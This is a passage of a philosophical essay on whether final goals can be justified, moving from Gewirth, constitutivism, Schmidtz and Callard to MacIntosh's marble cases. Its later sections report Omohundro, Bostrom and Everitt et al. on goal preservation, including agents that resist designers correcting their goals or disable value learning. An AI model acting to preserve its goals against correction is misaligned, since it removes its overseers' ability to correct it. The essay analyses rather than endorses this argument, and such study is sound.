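The American philosopher Alan Gewirth, in *Reason and Morality* (1978), tried to get from one's own agency to everyone's by way of rights. He states his argument from the point of view of someone who is acting:

1. I act for a purpose that I have chosen.
2. So I regard this purpose as good, at least in the sense that I think it worth acting for.
3. I need freedom and well-being to act successfully for any purpose, so I must regard my own freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
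4. So I must claim a right to them, which means holding that other people ought not to take them away.
5. My ground for claiming this right is just that I am an agent with purposes, so I must accept that every such agent has the same right.

Gewirth uses "freedom" to mean controlling what one does by one's own unforced choice, and "well-being" to mean the general conditions for succeeding in one's purposes, beginning with life and health. The second step requires less than Korsgaard's first premise. *The Guise of the Objectively Good* lists Gewirth among the philosophers who think that people see their ends as good in some way, though not necessarily as fully justified. Gewirth can therefore accept Kahn's account of the careless doctor, who saw something good in getting home early but knew he ought to have done something else.

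Most critics attack the fourth step. A boxer needs to stay conscious to win, but he doesn't have to think that his opponent ought not to knock him out. Similarly, someone could regard his freedom as indispensable and defend it as hard as he can without making any claim about what others ought to do. Bernard Williams argued in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that a person who needs freedom need not see himself as laying down rules for everybody. Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that claiming a right makes sense only where people already share a practice of recognising rights. On his view, a person in a society without that practice could still need food and freedom, and could act without being able to claim a right to anything.

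Gewirth replies that an agent who refuses to claim the right must accept that others may take away his freedom and well-being, which conflicts with regarding them as things he must have. He cannot give up having purposes as he could give up boxing. The critic can answer that declining to say "you ought not to" is different from saying "you may". Deryck Beyleveld, who defended Gewirth at length in *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991), stresses that the claim in the fourth step is not yet a moral one. The agent makes it from his own point of view and because of his own needs, and he need not suppose that anyone else will recognise it.

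This makes the fourth step easier to accept but the fifth harder. If I claim the right only from my own point of view, consistency seems to require me to admit that every other agent will make a similar claim from hers. I can admit that without agreeing to respect their claims, as a chess player can admit that his opponent has as much reason to try to win. Beyleveld thinks this overlooks the basis of the claim, because if being an agent is enough to give me the right, it is enough to give it to anyone. But the critic will say that being an agent explains why I make the claim, not why the claim is true. Philosophers still disagree about this, and most have not accepted Gewirth's conclusion.

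Even if the last two steps fail, the first three give people some reason to look after their own freedom and well-being, though only because they need these for other purposes. This makes freedom and well-being instrumental goals for nearly everyone, but it doesn't show that any final goal is worth pursuing.

### Velleman's built-in aim

A third approach, called constitutivism, is to look for a goal in the nature of action itself. *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons* (Katsafanas 2018) defines it as the view that one can justify some claims about what people ought to do by showing that simply acting commits people to them. The usual comparison is with chess. Someone who moves the pieces without trying to checkmate her opponent is not really playing, so the aim of checkmate is part of playing chess, and it makes some moves better than others.

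J. David Velleman's *The Possibility of Practical Reason* claims that action also has an aim of this kind, without which nobody could act for a reason. He thinks the aim is to make sense to oneself. People want to understand what they are doing, and they act partly by doing what they would find intelligible. For much of his career, Velleman thought this aim works below conscious thought, so the fact that people rarely notice it would not count against his view.

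In *Responses to Critics*, Velleman (2014) illustrates the idea with someone who is crying uncontrollably, then pulls herself together and settles down to have a good cry. The crying at first just happens to her but then becomes something she does. Velleman thinks this is because she is now aware of her grief and sees crying as the thing that makes sense to do. On his view, a reason for an action is a consideration that would make the action intelligible, so her grief has become her reason for crying.

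If this is right, an agent can't reject the aim of making sense to itself as it could reject the conclusion of an argument, because a being without that aim would move about but never act. The theory depends on action having this aim, but people sometimes act in ways that baffle them. According to Walden, Korsgaard argues in her later work that all action aims instead at making the agent into a unified whole. This disagreement is a problem for constitutivists, since every agent is supposed to have the aim they disagree about.

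### Why be an agent?

In 2006 David Enoch argued that it doesn't matter which of them is right. He grants that action has a built-in aim but asks why anyone should care. He imagines a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without that aim. If someone tells the shmagent that it can't be an agent unless it aims to understand itself, it can reply that it is happy not to be one.

Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, explains the objection by going back to chess. Suppose that, given the rules and aim of chess, a player's best move is to advance her rook, but the building is about to collapse. Advancing the rook is still the best chess move, but she should leave. The aim of chess gives her a reason to move the rook only if she has a reason to be playing. Enoch thinks agency works the same way, so a constitutivist can establish only that if someone has a reason to be an agent, she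 has a reason to do what agency requires. The aim of agency can't settle whether she has a reason to be an agent.

Constitutivists reply that agency is unlike chess, because one can stop playing chess while deciding whether to continue. In *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, Ferrero (2009) points out that every other activity, including asking for reasons, is also an exercise of agency. Someone who asks why she should be an agent is already weighing reasons for and against doing something, which is what agents do. She may conclude that she should stop being one, but if she takes a sleeping pill for a good reason, she acts as an agent until she falls asleep. A real shmagent would be indifferent to reasons and so could not ask for one. Ferrero thinks that if it happened to make the sounds of Enoch's question, they would matter no more than the sounds of a trained parrot.

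The first of Enoch's two answers is that someone who can't leave the game of agency can still play it half-heartedly, without accepting its aim as her own. Ferrero replies that this makes sense for chess, where a person can go through the motions for some other purpose, but someone who goes through the motions of acting is still really acting.

Enoch's second, more serious answer is that even if nobody can escape agency, that doesn't make its aim worth having. Silverstein compares this to a person falling from a great height who can't stop. It makes no sense to ask whether she should be falling, but that hardly shows that falling is good. Enoch also thinks constitutivists are wrong to treat the doubter as an opponent they can disqualify. A philosopher who writes a paper arguing that writing papers is bad for philosophy may be inconsistent, but other people who write papers still have to consider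 whether she is right.

Silverstein thinks constitutivists should stop saying that agency is inescapable. A man can leave his office only by doing something in it, such as standing up, but that doesn't make the office inescapable. People likewise escape agency whenever they fall asleep, and they sometimes have good reason to, as when someone takes a general anaesthetic. He thinks the important point is that questions about reasons make sense only from an agent's point of view. If so, once the aim of agency has settled what an agent has reason to do, no further question about the agent's reasons remains. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* also argues that constitutivists don't need to give a reason to be an agent, because the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if there were no reason to be one. Hanson (2024), in *How and When to be a Constitutivist*,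 thinks that Enoch's objection fails completely against constitutivism about the norms for belief and loses much of its force in the moral case.

These replies seem to deal with the shmagent who asks from outside, but they deal less well with an ordinary agent who finds out that she has been trying to make sense to herself all along and wonders whether this is worth anything. According to Velleman's theory, she should answer by considering what it would make sense for her to do. She would then be judging the aim by its own standard, as the miser did with avarice. The constitutivist can point out that the miser has other standards available and the agent does not. But this difference shows only that she can't do without the aim, not that the aim is good.

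Enoch's position also has a problem. Ferrero notes that if someone needs a reason from outside agency to be an agent, she can also ask for a reason to engage in whatever wider activity supplies that reason, and so on without end. Therefore, only a reason that depends on no activity can meet Enoch's demand. Realists such as Parfit believe in such reasons, but they must then explain how anyone could know about them, which Street's evolutionary argument makes harder.

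### How much a goal of this kind can settle

Ferrero mentions another worry about constitutivism, that the nature of agency is too thin to yield any substantial principles. The more plausible it is that every agent has a particular goal, the less that goal seems to rule out. All three arguments face this difficulty when someone has to choose between two ordinary final goals, as when the runner has time either to keep running or to take up the piano seriously, and would do each for its own sake.

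Korsgaard's argument would require the runner to respect her own power of choice and other people's. This would exclude a goal such as dominating her neighbours, but it allows both running and the piano. Reath reports a consensus that Kant did not think reason requires any final goals apart from moral ones, and that most of Kant's followers share this view. Reath himself holds that reason guides such choices through the way people deliberate. For example, they should be able to say what makes a goal attractive, and should check their judgement against other people's. The runner could do all this and find that both running and the piano pass.

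By Gewirth's argument, she should not ruin her health or interfere with anyone else's freedom or well-being. The requirement about health might matter if running were bad for her heart. It also limits the ascetic somewhat, since he needs to stay well enough to go on fasting, but it gives him no reason to avoid pain that doesn't impair his ability to act.

Velleman's aim could favour one of the two. If she has run every morning for twenty years and thinks of herself as a runner, then running makes the most sense for her. But by the same reasoning, a habitual liar should go on lying if lying is what he would find most intelligible in himself. Velleman doesn't claim otherwise. According to the publisher's description of *How We Get Along*, he regards practical reasoning as "pro-moral" but does not think it requires people to act morally.

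His aim also gives no stable answer when the agent is going to change. If the runner takes the job that will leave her indifferent to running, then running makes sense to her now but won't in a year. She will be an agent who wants to understand herself at both times, so the aim gives her no reason to side with one self over the other.

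## Can goals justify one another?

The runner ran for her health and wanted health so that she could run, which left her with no obvious reason to pursue either goal. Some philosophers argue that in a larger or better-built circle of goals, each final goal could be justified by others, so that none would have to justify itself.

### Choosing a goal and pursuing it

*Choosing Ends* gives the most detailed circle of this kind. In it, Schmidtz adds a fourth type of goal to the final, instrumental and constitutive ones. His example is Kate, who as a teenager wanted a career but had no idea which one. Eventually she decided on surgery, went to medical school, and came to pursue surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her teenage goal "maieutic", after the method of midwifery attributed to Socrates, because she achieves it by giving birth to another goal.

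Schmidtz argues that people can choose a goal for one reason and pursue it for another. So even if Kate chose surgery in order to have a career, surgery can be a final goal for her and not just a means to having one. Similarly, a student who feels lukewarm about every subject might choose philosophy because she expects to come to find it worthwhile in itself. That expectation won't be her reason for reading philosophy once she is absorbed in it.

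The difference becomes clearer when the further goal disappears. If Kate wanted to be a surgeon only for the prestige, she would have no reason to carry on once she stopped caring about prestige. But her goal of settling on a career disappears as soon as she settles on one, and she still has her reasons to operate. She may go on valuing having a career, just as Schmidtz values his car when it is parked but doesn't need to chase it unless the brake fails.

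This reply works less easily for the broader goal of finding things to live for, which Schmidtz thinks lies behind choices of career, spouse and ideals. Nobody finishes doing that, so perhaps Kate pursues surgery, and even loves her husband, as a means to having something to live for. Schmidtz imagines that her husband dies in a car accident. If her devotion had been a means to having someone to live for, she should drop it and look for a replacement. She can't, because she had come to live for him in particular. This seems right about marriage but less obviously right about careers, since a surgeon who injures her hands might be content to teach instead. But Schmidtz's argument requires only that some goals work this way.

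### From survival to a loop

Even if Kate was rational to choose surgery, one can ask why she should want things to live for. Schmidtz gives three models of how a person's goals might fit together, and each extends the chain of reasons a little further.

The simplest model treats the goal of finding something to live for as given. Kate's choice of surgery is rational because it serves this goal. This model already goes beyond standard decision theory, but its chain of justification still ends with a goal that nothing justifies.

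Schmidtz's next model uses a claim about psychology to support that stopping point. People who have something to live for have a stronger will to survive, which improves their chances of surviving. So anyone who wants to survive has a reason to look for things to live for. This leaves survival as the goal that nothing supports, though most people have it by instinct rather than by choice.

Schmidtz doesn't want to leave survival unsupported either, partly because the will to survive can grow or fade depending on what people do with their lives. He compares it with a taste for broccoli. In Homer's story, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that the Sirens' song cannot lure him to his death. If he expected the Sirens to take away only his desire for broccoli, he would shrug and plan to eat something else. The desire to survive is different, Schmidtz thinks, because it resists its own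 loss and drives people to find things that make survival worthwhile. Once they have found such things, they need to survive in order to pursue them. This completes a loop, which for Kate runs roughly like this:

1. She studies anatomy as a means to being a surgeon.
2. She pursues surgery for its own sake, but choosing it was her way of settling on a career.
3. Settling on a career was one way of finding something to live for.
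4. Having something to live for helps her to survive.
5. She needs to survive in order to be a surgeon.

According to Schmidtz, this circle isn't vicious, because its links have empirical content. If people with careers and families gave up on life as easily as people without them, the fourth step would be false. But the runner's circle has empirical content too, so empirical content alone can't distinguish a good circle from a bad one.

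A more important difference may be that Schmidtz's loop takes years to complete. The teenage Kate instinctively wants to survive, which gives her a reason to look for a career. The adult Kate wants to survive so that she can operate on her patients and be with her family. Schmidtz agrees with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt that nobody can assess new goals without already caring about something. But he thinks this starting point need not go on supporting everything that comes later, and he compares it to a launching pad, which is left behind. A desire for happiness or a wish to avoid boredom could also serve as the starting point.

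### What the loop justifies

Someone could accept that every link is justified and still ask what justifies the loop as a whole. Schmidtz thinks that justifying every link justifies the whole loop. The links stand for choices, and if each of Kate's choices has a justification, there is no further choice to ask about.

This is plausible for many collections of choices, but less so when the support is circular. Suppose two strangers apply for a job and each names the other as a referee. Both have a reference, but the employer has no more reason to trust them than before. Schmidtz could reply that the employer wants evidence of a fact, whereas Kate's loop consists of reasons for choosing and isn't meant as evidence. That seems fair as long as the only question is whether Kate chose rationally. Schmidtz claims no more than this, since he says he aims to show that final goals can be rational as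 choices, not as ends in themselves. If Kate asks whether surgery is worth doing, rather than whether she was sensible to take it up, he can tell her only that it gives her a lot to live for.

There is also a problem with the launching pad. Kate's chain of reasons began with an instinct that she simply had. Her adult goals give her reasons to be glad she survived, but they can't have been her reasons at seventeen. Schmidtz could answer that only her present goals matter, and that all of them now have support. But her present goals, taken alone, look more like the runner's, since she needs to survive in order to operate, and her love of operating helps to keep her alive. So the loop seems either to begin with something unsupported or to have the same problem as the small circle.

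Schmidtz concedes in a footnote that his argument has no starting point for people who have no desire to live, unless some other desire can play the same role. He thinks this doesn't matter, because he set out to show only that a final goal could be rationally chosen, not that everyone's can be. But if a person lacks all the possible starting desires and asks why she should look for something to live for, the loop provides no answer.

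Another difficulty is that very different sets of goals could justify one another in the same way. Running, surgery and the ascetic's fasts can each give someone something to live for. Schmidtz compares goals by how much they give people to live for, which is more if pursuing the goal feels important, if they are good at it, and if it is hard enough to be a challenge. For example, Kate enjoys playing jazz guitar for its own sake, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so it will never give her the sense of competence she gets from surgery. Someone who wants only to be high on drugs would become less able to pursue other goals or care about them. Schmidtz thinks that even a perfectly contented chess champion may have chosen badly if his devotion to chess has weakened his ability to find anything else important.

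These comparisons rule out some goals and leave many others. Schmidtz accepts this, and thinks it can be rational to pick one of the remaining goals and hope to grow into it. People choose cars in the same way when no car is clearly best and going without one has become too inconvenient. This is sensible advice for a teenager with no settled goals. It helps less with the runner's job offer, because she already has a goal and the job would probably give her others that served her just as well. The widowed Kate suffers because her devotion outlives her husband, but the runner would lose her love of running along with the running. Her loop would close whether she kept running or took the job, so it gives her no reason to protect running in particular.

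### Revising goals so that they fit

Most people start with several final goals that partly conflict, rather than with a bare instinct. The philosopher Henry Richardson argues that they can reason about these goals by adjusting them to one another.

One way to do this is to make a goal more specific. Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, presents this as an alternative to finding means to a goal and to deducing what to do from a rule. People's goals, as first stated, are not strict rules that cover every case, so there is room to fill in the details. Suppose the runner wants to run every day and also wants to have breakfast with her children. She can decide that on school days the running she cares about is running at lunchtime. She doesn't have to find a higher goal that both of these serve. According to Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), she should avoid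 filling in the details arbitrarily by choosing the version that fits best with all her other goals.

A person can also replace a goal in this way. Garver's *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, a review of Richardson's book of the same name, describes someone who at first wants to be a doctor. The more he learns about medical training and a doctor's life, the more law school appeals to him. Law may only be a better means to a deeper goal, such as an interesting life. But if he had no clear idea of an interesting life until he compared the two careers, he worked out the deeper goal and the choice of career together.

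Richardson doesn't think that this kind of reasoning must begin from general principles. He thinks Sidgwick wrongly assumed that the most authoritative judgements must be the most general, when some of people's firmest convictions are about particular things. The runner may be surer that she shouldn't miss her daughter's birthday than she is of any theory of what makes a life good, and she can reject a theory that implies otherwise. No ultimate principle determines where the reasoning has to end, so the person deliberating decides when to stop. Garver points out that some people may not welcome this, because they may later reason their way out of a goal that they support with reasons today. They may feel safer accepting the goal without reasons.

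Looking for a good fit among goals can improve the set, but it is hard to show this way that the set was good to begin with. If running conflicts with breakfast, the runner could restore the fit by giving up either, and the requirement that her goals fit doesn't determine which. She will probably keep whichever fits better with the other things she cares about, but a person who cared about different things would keep the other. Richardson acknowledges in *Ultimate ends* (1994) that the people in his examples begin with broadly Aristotelian or liberal commitments, and that this raises a suspicion of circularity.

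### Yudkowsky on questioning one's own mind

Perhaps this kind of circularity is unavoidable, and not only for goals. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that it is unavoidable for beliefs. He takes up Hume's problem of induction, and also asks why he should trust Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts. He answers that these ways of thinking have worked well so far, and that natural selection would have eliminated brains that were hopeless at prediction. Both parts of the answer rely on the ways of thinking he is trying to defend. Yudkowsky admits this, but thinks people should still question everything, including their own standards, using the best thinking they currently have, because they have nothing else to use.

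Yudkowsky distinguishes this from ordinary circular reasoning with the example of a sheet of paper on which someone has written that everything on the sheet is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. A person who believed the sheet still couldn't explain how its contents came to match the world. Yudkowsky thinks he can explain how a brain shaped by natural selection might come to match the world, even though he has to use that brain to do so.

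Yudkowsky also imagines beings who think that the more often something happens, the less likely it is to happen again. When asked why they keep using a rule that never works, they reply that it has never worked before. They are consistent, and their own standards give them no reason to change. He accepts that no argument could persuade every possible listener, just as none could persuade a rock.

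Part of this carries over to goals. A miser who still cares a little about his friends can use that concern to question his avarice without first giving up all his goals. But Yudkowsky's imaginary beings will keep finding that their predictions are wrong, whereas the miser may keep making money just as he hoped. Yudkowsky says the point of examining one's thinking is to win, not merely to be consistent, but what counts as winning depends on one's goals.

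The explanation from natural selection doesn't easily extend to goals either. An animal that wrongly expects the ice to hold is likely to drown, so selection favours brains that get such things right. If Street is right, selection didn't favour true beliefs about value in the same way, so people can't trust their goals for the reason Yudkowsky gives for trusting their brains.

### The coherent Caligula

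Philosophers describe a man called the coherent Caligula, after the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty. His goals all support one another and are all organised around making other people suffer. He has examined them carefully and found that they fit together. He is good at tormenting people, finds it challenging, and has plenty to live for. If mutual support is enough to justify goals, his are justified, and many people would take this as a good reason to reject the circular answer.

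Amit (2018), in *Rational Desire and Organic Holism of Justification*, defends a version of the circular answer against this objection. He is mainly concerned with what makes a goal valuable from the agent's own point of view, and he thinks a goal has to further and sustain the person's other goals as well as be consistent with them. In a well-known example by Warren Quinn, a man turns on every radio he sees that is off, though he doesn't want to hear anything. A test of consistency would allow this, since it needn't conflict with his other goals, but it fails Amit's requirement because turning on radios does nothing for the man's friendships or his work.

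Amit also raises a problem for any view on which goals become valuable by fitting a pattern. Arranging worthless goals in a pattern can't make them valuable, and if the goals are already valuable, the pattern isn't what justifies them. He answers that a desired goal starts out potentially valuable and becomes actually valuable as it grows together with the person's other goals, much as a developing organ takes on its function by working with the rest of the body. This helps explain how a whole could give its parts something they lacked, but it doesn't show whether the whole is good, which we need to know to justify a set of goals. A heart has a function because it helps keep an animal alive, whether or not the animal's life is a good one.

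To deal with Caligula, Amit adds that human beings need warmth and approval from others and acquire their values through an upbringing that depends on other people. A desire to torture people gets in the way of this, so a human Caligula's goals would not really support one another. Amit says this argument isn't conclusive and allows that a creature with a very different nature could be a coherent Caligula. He also thinks that a human scoundrel whose present goals give him no reason to act morally may still have a reason to become the kind of person who would.

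This is probably the best reply for someone who wants to keep the circular answer and reject Caligula. It works well against a man who is cruel to everyone, since he is unlikely to have friends, but less well against someone who is cruel only to outsiders. A slave trader could love his children and have neighbours who respect him and might even admire him for his trade. Whether his cruelty harms his other goals depends a lot on the society he lives in. Even where the reply succeeds, it relies on facts about human needs to rule out the cruelty, because mutual support between goals would not rule it out alone.

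A defender could instead accept that a coherent Caligula would be justified by his own standards, as Street accepts that a man who is consistently indifferent to future Tuesdays makes no mistake. Other people would still have excellent reasons to stop Caligula. I think this position is consistent, but it makes justification less reassuring, because goals can fit together and still be terrible.

### Callard on acting for a value one barely grasps

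The circular answer begins with the goals a person already has, which makes it hard to explain how she could have a reason to acquire an entirely new one. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, argues that checking one's values for coherence can't bring about such a change. A feminist might conclude from her other values that she ought to care about a form of political activism that doesn't interest her. She has then changed her mind about what she ought to value, but she may still not care about the activism.

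She could try to make herself care about it, as people who want to be healthy join a gym hoping they will come to like exercise. Callard objects with a dilemma adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If the new value follows from values the person already has, she is only working out what she was already committed to. If it doesn't, she isn't responsible for acquiring it.

Callard's solution is a process she calls aspiration. Suppose the runner takes up the piano, partly to spend time with a musical friend and partly because she suspects there is more in the music than she can hear. She practises pieces that bore her, tries to hear what her teacher hears, and feels she ought to be further along. Callard would say the runner has a "proleptic" reason. One side of it, her friend's company, makes sense to her now, but only the person she is trying to become will fully understand the other.

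On this account, the later self sets the standard for the earlier one, because the runner's attempts to appreciate music succeed or fail by comparison with what she would hear as an accomplished pianist. Her present desires can still cause her to practise, so this doesn't mean that the future causes the past.

Callard's aspiring pianist differs from Schmidtz's Kate, who wanted a career and could have been satisfied with any of several. The pianist wants music in particular, because of something she has begun to notice in it. But it isn't clear that this justifies her new goal. Suppose a boy admires a local gangster, senses something attractive in that way of life, and works at becoming ruthless. If he succeeds, he will fully appreciate what he once only glimpsed, and he will see his early efforts as clumsy attempts to get it right. He seems to have gone through the same process as the pianist.

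Callard describes aspiration as a form of learning, which suggests one way to distinguish the pianist from the gangster. The pianist learns that music is worth caring about, but the gangster can't learn the same about ruthlessness because it isn't true. On this view, the value of music justifies the pianist's new goal, and she comes to know that value through aspiration. Parfit and Street, however, disagree about whether there are such values to know. If the later self's approval were enough to justify a new goal, every successful conversion would be justified.

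So Callard explains how people acquire final goals by their own efforts better than she explains why they should have them. Her account gives people some reason to be patient with goals they can't yet defend, since the best defence of music may be available only to those who have spent years on it. But it doesn't give the runner a reason to defer to whoever she would become in the new job, because she isn't trying to become indifferent to running and doesn't look up to the person she would be if she were indifferent. Callard contrasts aspiration with things that happen to someone, such as getting an ulcer or an inheritance, and the runner's indifference would be more like those.

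## Does having a goal give an agent a reason to keep it?

The runner may have a reason to protect her love of running without showing that running is worthwhile. She wants to run, and she will probably run less if she stops caring about it. So, judged by what she wants now, losing that love looks like a mistake. The best-known version of this argument is about machines that can rewrite their own goals.

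### The argument for goal preservation

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), which is based on the paper, he imagines an agent that loves books. If a malicious arsonist talked the agent into wanting to burn books, it would work against its original goal, so an agent that foresees this while it still loves books has a reason to prevent the change.

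Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent has an instrumental reason to keep its final goals, because it is more likely to act on them in the future if it still has them then. He calls this "goal-content integrity". He limits the argument to final goals, because an agent will often want to drop an instrumental goal when it learns of a better way to achieve its final goals.

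The argument compares two expected utilities. Write u_now for the agent's present utility function, and P(outcome | keep) for the probability of an outcome if the agent keeps its goals. Adding up over all the possible outcomes gives:

EU(keep) = Σ P(outcome | keep) × u_now(outcome)

EU(change) = Σ P(outcome | change) × u_now(outcome)

The probabilities differ because a later self with other goals would act differently. But u_now appears in both lines because the agent makes the choice now, using its present preferences.

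Suppose the runner assigns a value of 100 to a year in which she runs regularly and 20 to a year in which she hardly runs. If she keeps loving running, she has a 90 per cent chance of running regularly. If she becomes indifferent, the chance is 10 per cent.

EU(keep) = 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92

EU(change) = 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28

So she should try to keep her love of running. Her later self might give 100 to a year of free mornings and 60 to a year of running. On that scale, the change scores 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 96. This doesn't show that the change is better than keeping her goal, because the 96 and the 92 are on different scales, and the argument doesn't use the later one.

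### Which self-modifying agents keep their goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved a version of this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). In their model, an agent acts on the world at each step and chooses its utility function for the next step. They compare three kinds of agent.

| Kind of agent | Which utility function it uses to score the future | How it expects its later self to act | What it does |
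|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at the time | As it now plans, whatever it changes | Adopts a utility function that gives everything the top score |
| Ignorant | Its present one | As it now plans, whatever it changes | Has no preference between changing and not changing |
| Realistic | Its present one | According to the changes it has made | Makes only harmless changes |

They give the example of an agent that plays chess for rewards between 0 and 1. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every situation a 1. The hedonistic agent uses the bug. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, its expected total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the highest possible. It then has no reason to play good chess. The ignorant agent might make the change by accident, because it doesn't realise that the change would affect its play.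 The realistic agent leaves the bug alone, because it wants to win and can tell that a later self with a guaranteed 1 wouldn't try to.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version it turns itself into will also act optimally by the original utility function. The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to compute faster. An earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) assumed that the agent changes itself only when it strictly gains from the change. Everitt and colleagues drop that assumption, so their result also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

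The model assumes that the agent knows exactly what each change to itself would do. The theorem also leaves open whether the agent would tamper with the chess program to get high rewards without winning, which it could do without changing its utility function.

More basically, the theorem doesn't show why an agent should be realistic rather than hedonistic. Everitt and colleagues say it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, since that is what they maximise. The hedonistic agent is consistent. It cares about how satisfied it will be later, and some people think about their own futures similarly. If the runner cared only about being content with her life next year, she might be happy to let the job change her.

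### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that the later self's actions matter to the goal. Suppose the runner has promised to run with her daughter every morning and would keep the promise even if running bored her. Then she is 90 per cent likely to run either way, both lines come to 92, and she has no reason to protect her love of running in order to keep running.

When a goal concerns the wider world, the strength of an agent's reason to keep it often depends on how much the agent can affect the outcome. A woman who wants malaria eradicated will give less money if she stops caring, but her donations have only a small effect on whether it happens. She therefore has some reason to protect her concern, though perhaps not enough to justify much trouble. An extremely powerful machine would have a stronger reason, because its later actions could largely determine whether it achieved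 its goal.

A second assumption is that nobody rewards the change. If the new job brought other benefits worth 70 on the runner's present scale, taking it would be worth 98 in total, and she should accept even though she'd lose her love of running. Everitt and colleagues exclude such rewards by assuming that what the agent observes in the world doesn't depend on how it has modified itself. They call this assumption mainly technical, but it matters a lot when other agents can detect and respond to one's goals.

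For example, Bostrom points out that an agent may miss out on deals because others don't trust it to keep its word. It could then better achieve its present goals if it made keeping its word a final goal and let others verify this. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a similar case, in which an agent comes to value revenge for its own sake so that its threats to retaliate are credible. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) suggests that criminal AI systems might accept law-abiding goals to avoid being locked up.

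*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would choose between keeping this goal and caring about ecosystems instead by considering which would lead to more paperclips, so it would normally keep the goal it has. But suppose a more powerful AI captures it and orders it to change its goal. If refusing would lead to fewer paperclips than obeying, it should change its goal.

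The argument also assumes that the present goal doesn't depend on what the agent later learns or wants. If the runner really wants to spend her mornings on whatever she finds worthwhile at the time, she already gives a high score to a future in which she prefers free mornings and has them. She might also want to allow for the possibility that a change of goal would correct a mistake.

Bostrom thinks people often let their values drift because they don't know exactly what their final goals are. He also mentions people who decide to have a child although they don't particularly like children. They may expect to love the child for its own sake once it arrives, and may already want to become parents who feel that way.

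Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent that learns its values by replacing one utility function with another will want to switch the learning off, because its present function gives it no reason to serve the next one. It will also resist designers who try to correct a badly chosen goal. An agent has a reason to let the learning continue only if its present goal already gives weight to the result.

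### Giving up a goal in order to achieve it

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh has a general theory that covers cases in which others reward a change of desire. In *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences* (1993), he imagines that he has many marbles and you have none. You want as many of his as you can get, and he is tired of guarding them. He offers you five if you come to want exactly five, since you would then pass up chances to steal more. If you decline, you get nothing. Five marbles would satisfy your present desire better than none, so MacIntosh thinks you should replace it with the desire for exactly five. The new desire will also be satisfied.

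In MacIntosh's second case, someone will give you five marbles only if you come to hate marbles. By the time he forces them on you, you will wish you had none. MacIntosh thinks you should still accept, because you are choosing now, and now you want marbles.

He bases both answers on the rule that a set of preferences is rational only if no other set would do more to achieve the first set's aims. In many everyday cases, different preferences would better achieve the aims of the ones you have. For instance, someone might be more willing to lend you money if you were less fond of it. The toxin puzzle, in which a person can earn a million dollars by intending to drink an unpleasant poison, is a stranger example.

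MacIntosh thinks that a rational person can start wanting something just because wanting it would be useful, much as she can start believing something because of the evidence. Even if she can't change her desires this directly, she might be able to change them through hypnotherapy, a pill or a different set of friends. She could then at least use the rule to decide which changes to arrange.

*Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons* (2001) explains how the rule can recommend either keeping a goal or giving it up. If having the goal affects the world only through the agent's own actions, the agent should keep it, because keeping it makes success more likely. If other people respond to the agent's having the goal, giving it up may do more to achieve it. If keeping the goal and giving it up would have the same effect, the agent may do either. The argument for goal preservation therefore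 applies the rule to a special case, that of agents whose goals nobody else reacts to.

This also affects how MacIntosh sees the choice Schmidtz describes, in which someone who wants to survive takes on new goals to have something to live for. A person who grows bored and careless might live longer if she wanted to raise children. MacIntosh accepts that this could be a good strategy for her, but thinks a fully rational person wouldn't need it, because wanting above all to survive should be enough to make her careful. This may be true of an ideal agent, but most people do get bored, so they have reasons to acquire new goals even if a perfectly rational agent wouldn't.

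### Prudence, satisfaction and identity

The second marble case looks imprudent because you would be setting yourself up for frustration. MacIntosh replies that this frustration doesn't matter by your present preferences, which are the only ones you can choose with. He also doesn't think the hatred of marbles would be irrational once you had it. Giving it up wouldn't make the person forcing marbles on you stop, so the hatred wouldn't defeat its own aim. If someone later offered to spare you further marbles on condition that you came to want them forced on you, then by MacIntosh's rule you should change again.

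MacIntosh also doubts that rationality always requires people to take account of preferences they expect to have later. Suppose a man wants to spend his money on films and knows that at fifty he will wish he had bought a house. MacIntosh argues that if the man treated both preferences as relevant now, he would have to choose as though he preferred films to a house and also a house to films. That doesn't seem to follow, because the man could give each preference some weight and save half the money, as couples compromise when they want different holidays.

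MacIntosh could still ask why the man should give his later wish any weight if he doesn't care about it now. Instrumental rationality requires people to do what will probably bring about what they want, and he thinks any further requirement has to follow from that. Thomas Nagel thinks someone who ignores his foreseen desires treats his future self as less real than his present one. MacIntosh agrees that a person who cares about his later wishes has reason to serve them, but not that everyone must care about them. They disagree about whether rationality requires more than pursuing present aims, and the marble cases alone can't settle that.

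Another objection is that a desire can be satisfied only while someone has it. If you want as many marbles as possible but stop wanting them before you get any, getting them doesn't seem to satisfy that desire. MacIntosh answers by separating the satisfaction of a desire from any benefit to the person. A man who buys life insurance wants his family to be secure after his death. If they are, his desire is satisfied, although he is no longer alive to want it or benefit from it. An adult who inherits the baseball cards he wanted as a child is no better off if he no longer cares about them. MacIntosh thinks rational agents try to make what they want now more likely, whether or not they will still want it when it comes.

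The insurance example shows that some goals can outlast the desire for them. But MacIntosh accepts that people sometimes want to keep wanting a thing while they have it, and giving up the desire can't achieve that. The runner's goal is probably like this. If she wants to run and to love it, trading her love of running for daily runs would give her only part of what she wants.

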